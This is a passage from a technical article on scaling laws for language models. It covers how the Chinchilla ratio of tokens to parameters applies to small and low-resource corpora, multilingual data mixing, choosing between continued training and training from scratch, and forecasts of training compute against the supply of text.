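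These sizes also lie outside the range of the 2022 measurements. Hoffmann and colleagues trained no model on fewer than 5 billion tokens, 5 to 100 times as much text as in the table, and their loss formula fitted worst on the runs that used the least compute. *Honey, I Shrunk the Language* (Deshpande, Pechi and colleagues, 2023) covers models with as few as about 1 million parameters, trained to fill in hidden words. Below 2.2 × 10^15 FLOPs, their loss no longer fell smoothly as compute grew. The model in the table trained on 50 million tokens would use a third of that compute.

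Fitting a separate scaling law for each language would avoid the extrapolation, but it needs many training runs that don't repeat text. *ATLAS* (2025) notes that such runs are hard to collect even for Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili.

### The vocabulary table

A vocabulary table with 50,000 entries and a width of 256 has 12.8 million parameters. With 250 million tokens of training text, the rule limits the whole model to 12.5 million parameters, so the table alone exceeds the limit. Using a separate table for the output layer would bring the two tables to 25.6 million parameters.

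At this scale, the amount of text a model needs also depends on which parameters the developer counts. One small model described below has 16 million parameters, of which 3 million are outside the embedding table. At 20 tokens per parameter, it needs 320 million tokens if the developer counts all parameters and 60 million if the developer excludes the embedding table.

Many entries in a large vocabulary get little training. Suppose token frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common entry appears 1/n as often as the most common one. The rarest of 50,000 entries would then appear about 90 times in 50 million tokens, and about twice in 1 million.

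A smaller vocabulary helps with both problems. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), a study of how models store common phrases, fitted a vocabulary of 8,192 entries to a corpus of 150 million tokens and used it for models of 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. At a width of 256, the embedding table for a vocabulary of that size takes only 2.1 million parameters, which leaves room for 13 layers in a 12.5-million-parameter model. However, a smaller vocabulary splits the text into more tokens, so developers have to compare models with different vocabularies in bits per byte.

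### How much text a token holds

Token count is a poor measure of how much text a developer has. Khmer takes 3.91 times as many bytes as English to express the same content, largely because of how computers encode its script. Chang and colleagues correct for this by measuring every corpus in equivalent English bytes, and they train a separate tokeniser with 50,000 entries for each language. Even so, the equivalent of 1 gigabyte of English comes to very different numbers of tokens in different languages.

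| Language | Tokens | Parameters at 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian (Cyrillic script) | 184 million | 9.2 million |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 207 million | 10.4 million |
| English | 214 million | 10.7 million |
| Somali | 303 million | 15.1 million |
| Georgian | 355 million | 17.7 million |

The rule would make the Georgian model almost twice as large as the Cyrillic Serbian one for what is meant to be the same amount of content. The correction for script is an estimate, so some of the difference may be real. Limisiewicz and colleagues advise keeping the number of bytes per parameter constant. This works when a developer changes tokeniser within one language, but between scripts it brings back the problem seen with Khmer.

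### Basque, Spanish, Swahili and Finnish

The most direct test of model size on small corpora is *Scaling Laws for BERT in Low-Resource Settings* (July 2023), in which Urbizu, San Vicente and colleagues trained BERT models of 16 million, 51 million and 124 million parameters on 5 million, 25 million and 125 million words in each of four languages, 36 models in all. BERT models learn by filling in hidden words. They don't write text, but developers can fine-tune them to classify it or pick out names.

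Every model received 500,000 updates, or about 500 passes over the largest corpus and 12,500 over the smallest. Weight decay was always 0.01, a tenth of the value that Kim and colleagues describe as usual. The settings were the same for every size.

With so many passes and so little regularisation, the models overfitted heavily. On 5 million words of Basque, the validation loss of the 16-million-parameter model rose from 4.67 after 100,000 updates to 5.03 after 500,000. Over the same period, the loss of the 51-million-parameter model rose from 5.95 to 8.48. Judged by loss alone, the larger model was far too large for this amount of text.

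The 51-million-parameter model's usefulness hardly changed, however. Over the same updates, the share of hidden words it guessed correctly fell from 33.6 to 32.4 per cent, and its score for finding names in Basque text stayed at 70.1. A likely reason is that accuracy depends only on the model's top guess, whereas loss depends on the probability it gives the right word. A model that gives the right word a probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred is wrong either way, but its loss on that word is three times as high.

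Larger models mostly did better after fine-tuning. The table gives scores for finding and classifying names in Basque, where 100 is perfect.

| Parameters | 5 million words | 25 million words | 125 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 63.9 | 72.2 | 74.1 |
| 51 million | 70.1 | 79.1 | 83.0 |
| 124 million | 73.1 | 79.1 | 84.6 |

Across four tasks in four languages, the largest model scored highest in 12 of the 16 cases when trained on 125 million words, in 8 when trained on 25 million and in 9 when trained on 5 million. Extra text still mattered more than extra parameters. The smallest model trained on 125 million words was slightly better at finding names in Basque text than the largest trained on 5 million.

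The largest model was sometimes less accurate than a smaller one at filling in hidden words. With 25 million words of training text, the 51-million-parameter model was more accurate than the 124-million-parameter model in all four languages. Nobody tuned the weight decay or stopped training early, so the result could reflect these settings as much as model size.

The evidence is that the 2022 rule gives models that are too small for languages with little text. At the rule's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a corpus of 125 million words calls for roughly 6 million to 12 million parameters, depending on how many tokens each word takes. The model that did best on that corpus is at least ten times larger, though the exact factor means little because BERT models learn a different task from the models behind the rule. Urbizu and colleagues conclude instead that small models need more text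 than the rule gives them. But they take the rule that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion to mean that their numbers should be equal, so their comparison matches 86 million parameters with 86 million tokens.

They also compared two model sizes at similar compute, training the 51-million-parameter model for 500,000 updates and the 124-million-parameter model for 200,000. The larger model scored higher in 11 of the 16 cases, but most of the gaps were small and it used about a third more compute.

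Some of these tests are too small to separate the models. The Basque test of whether a sentence answers a question has only 238 examples, so a score of about 75 per cent has a typical sampling error of 2.8 points. With 25 million words, the 51-million-parameter model scored 76.4 and the 124-million-parameter model scored 72.7, a difference that could easily be chance. Each score is an average over five runs, but those runs repeated only the fine-tuning, so the results don't show how much separately pre-trained models vary.

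### Goldfish: 350 languages

The Goldfish project of 2024 produced 1,154 models, each trained on text in one of 350 languages. Chang and colleagues used two model sizes, the smaller one for smaller amounts of text.

| Text (equivalent English) | Tokens, roughly | Parameters | Training tokens per parameter, ten epochs | Parameters at 20 to 1, one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MB | 1 million | 39 million | 0.26 | 50,000 |
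| 10 MB | 2 million | 39 million | 0.5 | 100,000 |
| 100 MB | 20 million | 125 million | 1.6 | 1 million |
| 1 GB | 200 million | 125 million | 16 | 10 million |

For a 5-megabyte corpus, the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter would allow one parameter for each entry in the vocabulary. Goldfish models trained on 100 megabytes or more are about 12 to 125 times larger than the rule allows, and the others are hundreds of times larger. If all ten epochs count as training text, the 1-gigabyte models have 16 tokens per parameter, close to the rule's 20.

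Chang and colleagues based these sizes on earlier work, some of it their own, in which larger models did no better than smaller ones on very small corpora. They did not train several sizes on each Goldfish corpus, so the best size for each was not measured. They did little tuning, to avoid favouring any language. Their published settings include dropout of 0.1, which switches off a random tenth of the network's internal signals at each training step, but no weight decay. At 5 megabytes, training for more than ten epochs often caused overfitting. Large batches did too, so they cut the batch from about 32,000 tokens at 1 gigabyte to about 2,000 at 5 megabytes.

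On sentences translated into many languages, the Goldfish models had an average perplexity 13 per cent lower than XGLM 4.5B, a multilingual model with 4.5 billion parameters, and 11 per cent lower than MaLA-500, which has 10 billion. They did worse than the larger XGLM 7.5B in 28 of the 30 languages it covers, most of which have plenty of text. A small model dedicated to one language can therefore be worth training. The comparison does not isolate the effect of model size, however, because the multilingual models were also trained on different text, often with very little in the language concerned.

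Small models trained on this little text have clear limits. When given the start of a sentence about goldfish, the English model trained on 5 megabytes got stuck repeating a phrase. The one trained on 1 gigabyte wrote a grammatical sentence but wrongly placed goldfish, a freshwater fish, in the sea. On reasoning tests, the Goldfish models scored close to chance, as did multilingual models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

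Compute was a minor constraint. The whole project took the equivalent of about 15,600 hours on one Nvidia A6000 processor, or an average of 13.5 hours per model.

### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train the best model on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Its main limits are 100 million and 10 million words. The rules count words because one word can become several tokens, as *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out. The 100-million-word corpus is about 150 million tokens or slightly more, so the competition is a good guide to what works at this scale, at least in English.

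The winners of the 2023 BabyLM Challenge used LTG-BERT, a transformer design for small corpora. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) also reports strong results from shorter training passages and from student models that learn from a teacher. For the 2024 round, *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reports a strong link between training compute and average score across 31 entries. Compute rises with both model size and the number of passes over the training text, so the link doesn't show which of them helped.

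The organisers found that more epochs improved results that year, and for 2025 they limited the text a model could train on, counting repeats, to ten times the size of each corpus. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the link between compute and score then largely disappeared from the two text-only tracks. This suggests that many of the earlier gains came from longer training, though the entries also changed.

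The organisers' baseline for 2025 was GPT-BERT, the previous winner, which learns both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one. They gave it about 120 million parameters for 100 million words of text and 31 million for 10 million words. Over ten epochs, the larger model trained on about 13 tokens per parameter and the smaller on about 5. No entry in the larger model's track beat its overall score.

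Design made a large difference between models of similar size. GPT-2 Small, a plain transformer that also has about 120 million parameters, averaged 55.4 on the language tasks after ten epochs, while the best-rounded GPT-BERT version averaged 62.7. The two also used different learning rates and batch sizes. A developer with a small corpus may gain more from a better training method than from doubling the model's size.

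The 2026 round kept the same limits on text and added a track that combines English, Dutch and Chinese (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). None of the rounds compared several model sizes under the same recipe.

### From 1.3 billion to 2.7 billion parameters

Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2024), in *Training Bilingual LMs with Data Constraints in the Targeted Language*, treated German as a language with little text. They trained models of 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on either 250 million or 1 billion German tokens, which they repeated to fill 5 per cent of the training. English text filled the rest.

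With 250 million German tokens, the larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one on six question-answering tests translated into German. Validation loss showed that the larger model clearly overfit from a quarter of the way through training, while the smaller one overfit little or not at all. With 1 billion German tokens, the larger model did clearly better. Seto and colleagues conclude that a model of 2.7 billion parameters needs at least 1 billion tokens in the target language to be worth training. About 40 of the languages in mC4, a large multilingual web corpus, have fewer than that.

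However, the larger model also trained for more steps on longer passages, so it processed about three times as many tokens in total. Because the German share stayed at 5 per cent, it repeated the German text about three times as often.

| German text | Passes, 1.3 billion parameters | Passes, 2.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 250 million tokens | 21 | 63 |
| 1 billion tokens | 5 | 16 |

The larger model had seen the 250 million tokens about 16 times when it began to overfit. It did better when German made up a smaller share of its training, which also suggests that repetition was part of the cause. Weight decay was 0.01, as in the BERT experiments, but Kim and colleagues found that the best values for a corpus of 200 million tokens were 80 to 320 times higher. This overfitting is a reason to be cautious about scaling up a standard recipe on a small corpus, but it can't show that 2.7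 billion parameters are too many for 250 million tokens.

### How to pick a size

Since none of these studies tuned weight decay for each size, a developer has to test a few sizes on the actual corpus. These tests take little compute because the corpus is small.

The developer should first remove duplicates and set aside whole documents as held-out text. If copies of the held-out text remain in the training set, a larger model will look better simply because it memorises more. Chang and colleagues found thousands of matches with the test sentences in their Samoan corpus. A million held-out tokens is a reasonable amount, and a second set, which the developer uses only once at the end, guards against choosing settings that happen to suit the first. Models of every size should use the same tokeniser, trained on the corpus itself, with perhaps 8,000 to 16,000 entries.

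A good middle size for the grid is half a parameter per unique token, counting the parameters in the vocabulary table. Ten epochs of training then give 20 training tokens per parameter. This ratio agrees with Chai and Xiong's experiments, and the larger Goldfish and BabyLM models are not far from it. The developer can add one size a quarter as large and one four times as large.

At each size, the developer should try several weight decays, for example 0.1, 0.4, 1.6 and 3.2, each with two learning rates, for a total of eight runs. The table shows the compute for up to 16 epochs, using the 6ND rule.

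| Unique tokens | Sizes to try (parameters) | All 24 runs at 10^15 operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 6, 25 and 100 million | 1.4 hours |
| 250 million | 31, 125 and 500 million | 35 hours |
| 1 billion | 125 million, 500 million and 2 billion | 23 days |

Small models rarely keep a processor fully busy, so the real times will be longer. With 1 billion tokens, it makes sense to tune the two smaller sizes fully, which takes about a quarter of the compute. The trend in their best values can then guide the choice of just two or three settings to try for the largest size.

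The number of epochs needs tuning too. Akimoto, Miyagawa and Oyamada (2024), in *M³ Scaling Law*, found that the best number depends on how small the corpus is compared with the amount of text that would be optimal for the compute budget, so a number copied from another project may be far off. The developer can record the validation loss after every epoch, and the final run's learning-rate schedule should end at the epoch where that loss was lowest.

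The best recipe at each size then needs at least three complete runs, from pre-training onwards, with different random seeds. In an invented example, three 125-million-parameter models have losses of 3.41, 3.42 and 3.43, and three 500-million-parameter models have losses of 3.39, 3.40 and 3.43. The averages differ by about 0.013 nats, which is less than the spread within the second group. The smaller model is the better choice because it uses a quarter of the compute per answer. If the model is meant for a particular task, the developer should also compare the candidates on that task, since loss and accuracy can diverge, as they did in the Basque experiments.

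Several signs in the training logs suggest that the settings are at fault and not the size:

- The training loss keeps falling while the validation loss rises, and stronger weight decay delays the rise.
- A large model reaches its lowest validation loss after only one or two epochs.
- The best weight decay is the highest one tried. The developer should then try higher values before comparing sizes.
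- The validation loss rises but accuracy on held-out text stays level, which means the model is becoming overconfident more than it is forgetting.
- Given the opening of a training document, the model reproduces the rest word for word.

A larger model is too large for a given corpus and training recipe if it still has a higher loss than a smaller model after weight decay is tuned. This holds only if the larger model's best weight decay lies inside the tested range and the gap in loss is wider than the spread between seeds.

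## Adding text from other languages

A developer with little text in the target language can fill the rest of a training run with text from a language that has plenty, usually English. The model then sees new tokens between repeats of the scarce text, and some of what it learns from English carries over to the target language. Akimoto and colleagues expect general abilities such as reasoning to carry over better than knowledge tied to one language. There are four main recipes.

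| Recipe | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| One language | The target language throughout, repeated as needed |
| Mixed throughout | Target text and English in constant proportions |
| Two stages | Mostly or only English, then mostly or only the target language |
| Continuing | The target language, starting from an existing multilingual model |

Adding English text changes how large a model seems worth training. If the model trains for k epochs on U unique tokens of the target language, and these make up a share r of all training tokens, the total is D = kU/r. Ten epochs over 100 million unique tokens give 1 billion training tokens, enough for 50 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. If English text makes up the other nine-tenths of the mixture, the total is 10 billion tokens, enough for 500 million parameters. Whether the larger model is better in the target language depends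 on how much training on English improves its performance in that language.

### Loss as the target share falls

He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, trained over 100 models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 23 languages, which they grouped into five families. They proposed that the loss on one family depends on that family's share of the training text, but not on which languages make up the rest. When they held the Romance languages at 20 or 50 per cent of the text and varied the split between Germanic and Slavic languages, the Romance loss hardly changed. But when they split the Indic languages into two groups, more text for one group clearly lowered the loss on the other, so text in one language helps a model with closely related languages.

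Their formula multiplies the Chinchilla loss by a power of the share:

L = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β) × r^(−γ)

D counts tokens in all languages. The exponent γ ranged from 0.068 for Germanic languages to 0.131 for Indic ones, so halving a family's share of the tokens raises the loss on that family by 5 to 10 per cent. At an Indic share of 7.9 per cent, the formula predicts a loss 39 per cent above that of a model trained only on Indic text, and the measured loss was 41 per cent above it.

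The exponent stayed the same across model sizes and amounts of text. So for a given share of target-language text and a given compute budget, the multiplier is the same for every model and doesn't affect which size is best. By this formula, a developer should choose the size that suits the whole mixture, however little of it is in the target language.

The formula also explains why mixing helps some developers and harms others. Extra text in other languages shrinks the text term but lowers the target share. With the constants for Germanic languages and a model of 397 million parameters, adding 10 billion tokens in other languages to 10 billion in the target language lowers the predicted loss from 3.18 to 3.13. With 50 billion of each, mixing raises it from 2.83 to 2.87.

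He et al. warn that the formula may fail for very small models, very small corpora and languages with a very small share of the training text. For a language with a share of zero, it gives an infinite loss, although a model trained only on Spanish would have a finite loss on German. The formula also doesn't account for overfitting. The smallest language family in their experiments had 41 billion tokens, about 200 times as many as the small corpora discussed above.

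### Repeating scarce text inside a mixture

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models with 101 million to 805 million parameters. They mixed a limited corpus, such as German, French, Swahili or mathematical text, with English text that never repeated. The best number of passes over the limited corpus rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. Overfitting began at about the same number of passes whether the corpus repeated because it was small or because it made up a large share of the mixture.

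Larger models overfitted sooner, but they still reached a lower loss on the target language at every training length, provided the share of target-language text suited the model. For 50 million German tokens, the best share was 9.5 per cent for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9 per cent for the 539-million-parameter model. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so both shares amount to roughly 20 passes over the German text. Seto and colleagues' 2.7-billion-parameter model did worse than their smaller one on 250 million German tokens, probably because the German share was too high for the larger model.

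*Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) compares mixing with tuning weight decay and the learning rate. In validation loss, mixing's advantage over tuning was equivalent to having 2 to 3 times as much unique target text. In task accuracy, it was equivalent to having 2 to 13 times as much, and the gap between the two measures widened as models grew. The formulas in this section all predict validation loss, so they may underestimate the benefit of mixing.

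### Crediting other languages' text

He and colleagues' formula treats all text outside the family alike. In *ATLAS*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues gave individual languages separate credit. They kept the Chinchilla formula but replaced D with a sum:

effective tokens = target tokens + Σ τ × tokens in each other language

The weight τ is the number of target-language tokens that one token in another language counts as. For example, if English had a τ of 0.1 for Swahili (an invented figure), 50 billion English tokens would count as 5 billion Swahili ones. The three languages that most often appear alongside the target get their own weights, and the rest share one. Repeated tokens count for less, as in the effective-token formula of 2023.

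The researchers ran 774 experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and text in more than 400 languages. They used R² to measure how well each formula predicted runs left out of the fitting. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Formula | Random runs | Largest models | Unseen language mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.64 | −0.99 | 0.61 |
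| He and colleagues | 0.67 | −0.65 | 0.70 |
| *ATLAS* | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

They also measured which languages help each other. For each pair, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of both languages and counted the tokens it needed to match a single-language model that had seen 42 billion. A score of zero means it needed exactly twice as many in total, so the second language neither helped nor hurt. They measured a few dozen pairs this way and estimated the rest from runs that used less compute. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Pairs that share a script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for other pairs. The average second language therefore did some harm, but a model that sees 42 billion tokens of the target language has little to gain from a second one. Larger models suffered less from unhelpful pairings.

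Models scaled in broadly similar ways across languages. In each language's fitted formula, model size and text have equal exponents, so the two should grow at the same rate. The exponents ranged from 0.26 for Swahili to 0.64 for French. The constants imply best ratios of about 110 tokens per parameter for Chinese, 160 for English and 200 for Swahili, all far above 20. These ratios are not safe to reuse, because even the smallest models trained on at least 15 billion tokens, which for Swahili means about 20 passes over the 770 million available. The Swahili fit also puts the lowest achievable loss at zero, which is impossible. Switching to a multilingual vocabulary cut the French ratio from about 130 to under 60.

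A model that must serve many languages equally well should be larger than one that serves a few. For K languages with equal shares, the researchers found that the size term grows as K^0.11 and the text term, at a fixed number of tokens per language, shrinks as K^0.04. To serve four times as many languages without raising the loss on any, a developer needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens. Each language needs about a third less text than before because text in the other languages makes up for the reduction.

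### The M³ scaling law

The formulas above assume that the proportions of the languages stay constant throughout training. In the 2026 version of their paper, Akimoto and colleagues cover one-language, mixed and two-stage training with a single formula, so a developer can compare them for the same corpus and compute. They paired English with Japanese, Indonesian and Swahili, using compute budgets from 6 × 10^16 to 10^18 FLOPs and models with about 0.4 million to 75 million parameters outside the vocabulary table.

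For models this small, 6ND is a poor estimate of compute. They therefore measured model scale, M, in FLOPs per token:

M = 72nd² + 12ndS

Here n is the number of layers, d the width and S the passage length, which was 4,096 tokens. The first part is the usual 6 FLOPs per parameter and the second is the compute for attention. In a network with 8 layers of width 624, the two parts are 2.2 × 10^8 and 2.5 × 10^8, so 6ND would leave out more than half the compute. With this measure, C is M times D.

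#### Excess size and repetition

The 2023 formula discounts excess model size by the same amount for any number of epochs. Akimoto and colleagues checked this by working backwards. From each measured loss on Japanese text, they calculated the scale that the Chinchilla formula would need to produce it. With one or two epochs, large models counted for nearly their full scale. With more epochs, they counted for less and less. The constant that limits the benefit of excess size, R_M, fitted this pattern:

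R_M = a/(k − 1)^b + c

At one epoch R_M is infinite, so there is no discount and the formula reduces to Chinchilla's. As k rises, R_M falls towards c and the discount grows. The Chinchilla formula already covers the undertraining of an oversized model on fresh text, but repetition brings a further loss. Lovelace and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the 2023 study's single-pass runs. Akimoto and colleagues use this version only for training on one language. For mixtures they keep R_M constant, because letting it vary made predictions for larger models worse.

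#### Two exponents for the target share

On Japanese text seen only once, mixing at a constant share multiplied the loss by r^(−0.102), much as in He and colleagues' experiments. Two-stage training did better at the same average share. If r_f is the target share in the final stage, the multiplier is

r_f^(−0.102) × (r/r_f)^(−0.043)

Suppose Japanese makes up an eighth of all training tokens. If it is mixed evenly through training, the final loss on Japanese is 24 per cent higher than that of an all-Japanese run of the same length. If the developer saves all the Japanese for a final stage with no English, the loss is only 9 per cent higher. In 307 further runs with three stages, the loss depended on the average share of Japanese and its share in the final stage, and how the earlier Japanese text was spread made almost no difference.

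The full law combines these parts:

L = (A/M'^α + B/D'^β + E) × share multiplier

M' is the model scale after the discount for excess size. D' is the discounted number of target tokens plus g times the number of English tokens. The weight g is 1 when the target text appears once and falls towards a floor of (1 − r)^ψ as the text repeats, so English loses the most value where the target share is large. The law has 11 fitted constants. Fitting it to all the runs together gives two share exponents for each language: 0.083 and 0.034 for Japanese, 0.057 and 0.018 for Indonesian, and 0.082 and 0.054 for Swahili.

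#### Recipe, epochs and size

Training on the target language alone works best when its corpus is large enough. Below a size that depends on the compute budget, it is better to train in two stages and save the target text for the second. Mixing the languages throughout training was never best, either in the formula's predictions or in the measured runs. The formula predicts this because of its exponents. For any average share of target text below 1, saving that text for a final stage gives a smaller multiplier and changes nothing else.

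The best number of epochs depends on how the corpus compares with D*, the amount of text that would be compute-optimal for the budget if target text were unlimited. Different budgets then fall on a single curve. The reason is that D* grows as C^(α/(α+β)). If the corpus grows in step with it, any given number of epochs leaves the model scale and the text at the same multiples of their optimal values as before. The size and text terms shrink by the same factor, and the ranking of epoch counts stays the same. This is exact for a fixed target share and approximate when the developer also chooses the share. When few epochs are needed, the curve is close to

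k ≈ r × D*/U

For most combinations of corpus and budget, the best model scale stayed within a factor of two of the compute-optimal scale for unlimited text, even when the corpus was far smaller than D*. Akimoto and colleagues therefore recommend the compute-optimal scale as a starting point.

#### How well it predicts unseen settings

In each test of the law, they held out the runs with the largest budgets, models or corpora, or those with extreme shares and epoch counts, and predicted them from the remaining runs. R² averaged 0.67 across the tests and the three languages.

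| Formula | All runs | Constant-share runs only |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| *ATLAS* | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Sedova and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| M³ | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The law was most reliable for larger corpora (0.85) and least reliable for longer runs and for 32 or more epochs (0.52 each). In one-language training, the version with a varying R_M scored 0.85, and the version with a constant R_M scored 0.75. On two-stage runs with a single pass over the target text, Sedova and colleagues' formula scored higher, at 0.75 against 0.63.

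Akimoto and colleagues trained each setting only once and kept weight decay at 0.1. With stronger weight decay, a developer might be able to train on one language alone at smaller corpus sizes than the law suggests.

### A decision for Japanese

Suppose a developer has a budget of 10^18 FLOPs, about 17 minutes on a machine sustaining 10^15 operations a second. With the constants fitted to the Japanese runs, D* is 3.3 billion tokens. The table gives the law's best setting for each recipe with two corpora. The mixtures use target shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

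| Unique tokens | Recipe | Japanese share | Epochs | FLOPs per token | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | One language | 1 | 3 | 3.3 × 10^8 | 2.21 |
| 1 billion | Mixed throughout | 1/2 | 2 | 2.5 × 10^8 | 2.34 |
| 1 billion | Two stages | 1/2 | 2 | 2.5 × 10^8 | 2.26 |
| 100 million | One language | 1 | 20 | 5.0 × 10^8 | 2.45 |
| 100 million | Mixed throughout | 1/2 | 16 | 3.1 × 10^8 | 2.46 |
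| 100 million | Two stages | 1/2 | 16 | 3.1 × 10^8 | 2.38 |

With 1 billion Japanese tokens, the developer should leave English out. With 100 million, the best plan is to train on 1.6 billion English tokens and then make 16 passes over the Japanese. The short formula for epochs gives 3.3 for the first case and 16.5 for the second, close to the full law. For training on 100 million Japanese tokens alone, it gives 33, well above the law's 20, because it ignores that later repeats help less.

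The chosen models are nearly the same size, although one corpus is ten times larger than the other. With 8 layers, a model that uses 3.1 × 10^8 FLOPs per token has a width of about 470 and 21 million parameters, and one that uses 3.3 × 10^8 has about 23 million parameters. Dividing the number of tokens in the smaller corpus by 20 would have given 5 million parameters. The rule N = √(C/120) would have given 91 million, partly because it ignores attention, which takes nearly 60 per cent of the compute in the 21-million-parameter model.

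A corpus that is large enough for one compute budget can be too small for a larger one. At 10^21 FLOPs, the fitted constants give a D* of about 140 billion tokens, so a developer with 1 billion Japanese tokens would need English text too. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the budget is a thousand times the largest that Akimoto and colleagues tested.

### Starting afresh or continuing

Developers can often skip the first stage, because others have already published multilingual models. *ATLAS* trained models on 1 trillion tokens in 420 languages, with 5 per cent English and at most 1.4 per cent of any other language. It then continued training them on one language at a time and compared them with models of the same size trained on that language from scratch. At 2 billion parameters, the continued model was better at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144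 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. *ATLAS* recommends continuing from a multilingual model when the number of training tokens is below that range, and training from scratch when it is above.

They also fitted the compute at which the two are equal:

C ≈ 1.1 × 10^6 × N^1.65

A figure caption in the paper gives a constant nine times larger, but that would put the crossover for a model with 2 billion parameters at 1.9 trillion tokens, far from the measured range, compared with 206 billion for the smaller constant.

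| Parameters | Tokens before starting afresh wins | Passes over 770 million Swahili tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 29 billion | 38 |
| 500 million | 84 billion | 109 |
| 2 billion | 206 billion | 267 |

The fit does not include the effect of repeating text. With dozens of passes over the same text, a model trained from scratch would probably overfit long before it caught up, so for a language with this little text, continuing to train an existing model is almost always the better choice.

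Starting from a published model also changes which sizes a developer can train. In the M³ law, the compute budget includes the English stage. With a published model, the developer needs compute only for the final stage. For a model with 2 billion parameters, 16 passes over 100 million tokens take about 1.9 × 10^19 FLOPs, or five hours on the machine above, while training from scratch on 1 trillion tokens would take more than four months. The developer can choose only from published sizes, but can run the final stage on two or three of them and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out text.

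## Using the rule to forecast future training runs

Developers of the largest models have plenty of text but can't test several sizes, because, as Hoffmann and colleagues note, it is usually feasible to train a model of that scale only once. Forecasters therefore apply the rule to runs far larger than any used to derive it. They project the compute of a future run, convert it into a model size and a number of tokens, and check whether that much text exists.

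### From compute to model size and text

Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database of notable models, reports that training compute has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOPs. A forecaster might therefore take 10^27 FLOPs for another run of the largest kind. At 20 tokens per parameter, C = 120N², so

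N = √(10^27/120) ≈ 2.9 trillion parameters

D = 20N ≈ 58 trillion tokens

Hoffmann and colleagues project that a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens, and training it takes about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOPs. A budget of 10^27 FLOPs is about eight times larger. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by √8, or about 2.8, gives 2.8 trillion parameters and 59 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' largest projection is for a model with 10 trillion parameters, which needs 216 trillion tokens.

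The inputs to the forecast are much less certain than the arithmetic. The rule covers only pre-training, but an estimate of total training compute also includes the reinforcement learning that follows. If half of the 10^27 FLOPs went to reinforcement learning, the forecast would drop to 2.0 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters used to process each token, so the stored model could be many times larger.

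A forecast for 10^27 FLOPs also extrapolates to more than 300,000 times the largest isoFLOP budget in the 2022 study, which was 3 × 10^21 FLOPs. At 10^27 FLOPs, the rounded constants published that year give 0.9 trillion parameters and 180 trillion tokens, while the corrected constants give 3.3 trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens.

### How much text there is

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, published by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues in June 2024, estimates the stock of usable, public, human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. In 2022 the same group estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use them up by 2024. The group raised its estimate because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as good as curated collections, and because models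 can train on the same text several times.

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens therefore already includes repeats. Epoch AI says that allowing for them multiplied the estimate by two to five, so the amount of unique text is roughly 60 trillion to 150 trillion tokens. A forecaster who treats all 300 trillion tokens as unique text and then plans four epochs counts the repeats twice.

By this estimate, there is enough text for a run of 10^27 FLOPs, which needs 58 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run that used a whole stock of D tokens would take 0.3D² FLOPs, or 2.7 × 10^28 FLOPs for 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated 5 × 10^28 FLOPs and expected developers to reach that in 2028. If the compute of the largest runs keeps growing 4.3-fold a year, the text they need will double each year and reach 300 trillion tokens by early 2029.

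Because compute grows as the square of the text, the tenfold range in the stock of text becomes a hundredfold range in compute, from 3 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^29 FLOPs. At the current growth rate, training compute would take about three years to grow that much.

The choice of ratio matters even more. The table shows the same 10^27 FLOPs split at different ratios. The first and third rows use the ratios at the ends of the range consistent with Besiroglu and colleagues' refit at this scale.

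| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5 trillion | 26 trillion | 9% |
| 20 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 19% |
| 40 | 2.0 trillion | 82 trillion | 27% |
| 200 (about that of Llama 3 70B) | 0.9 trillion | 180 trillion | 61% |
| 2,000 | 0.3 trillion | 580 trillion | 190% |

The last row is plausible. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that developers over-train frontier models by up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio to save compute during inference and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI calculated that this much over-training could also maximise a developer's profit, depending on how demand responds to quality. It projected that the stock of text would run out by 2027 if developers over-trained fivefold, and by 2025 if they did so a hundredfold. A forecast that assumes 20 tokens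 per parameter is therefore likely to overestimate model size and underestimate the text required.

### Once the text runs short

If the developer has already used all the text and doesn't repeat it, using four times as much compute requires a model four times as large, rather than twice as large.

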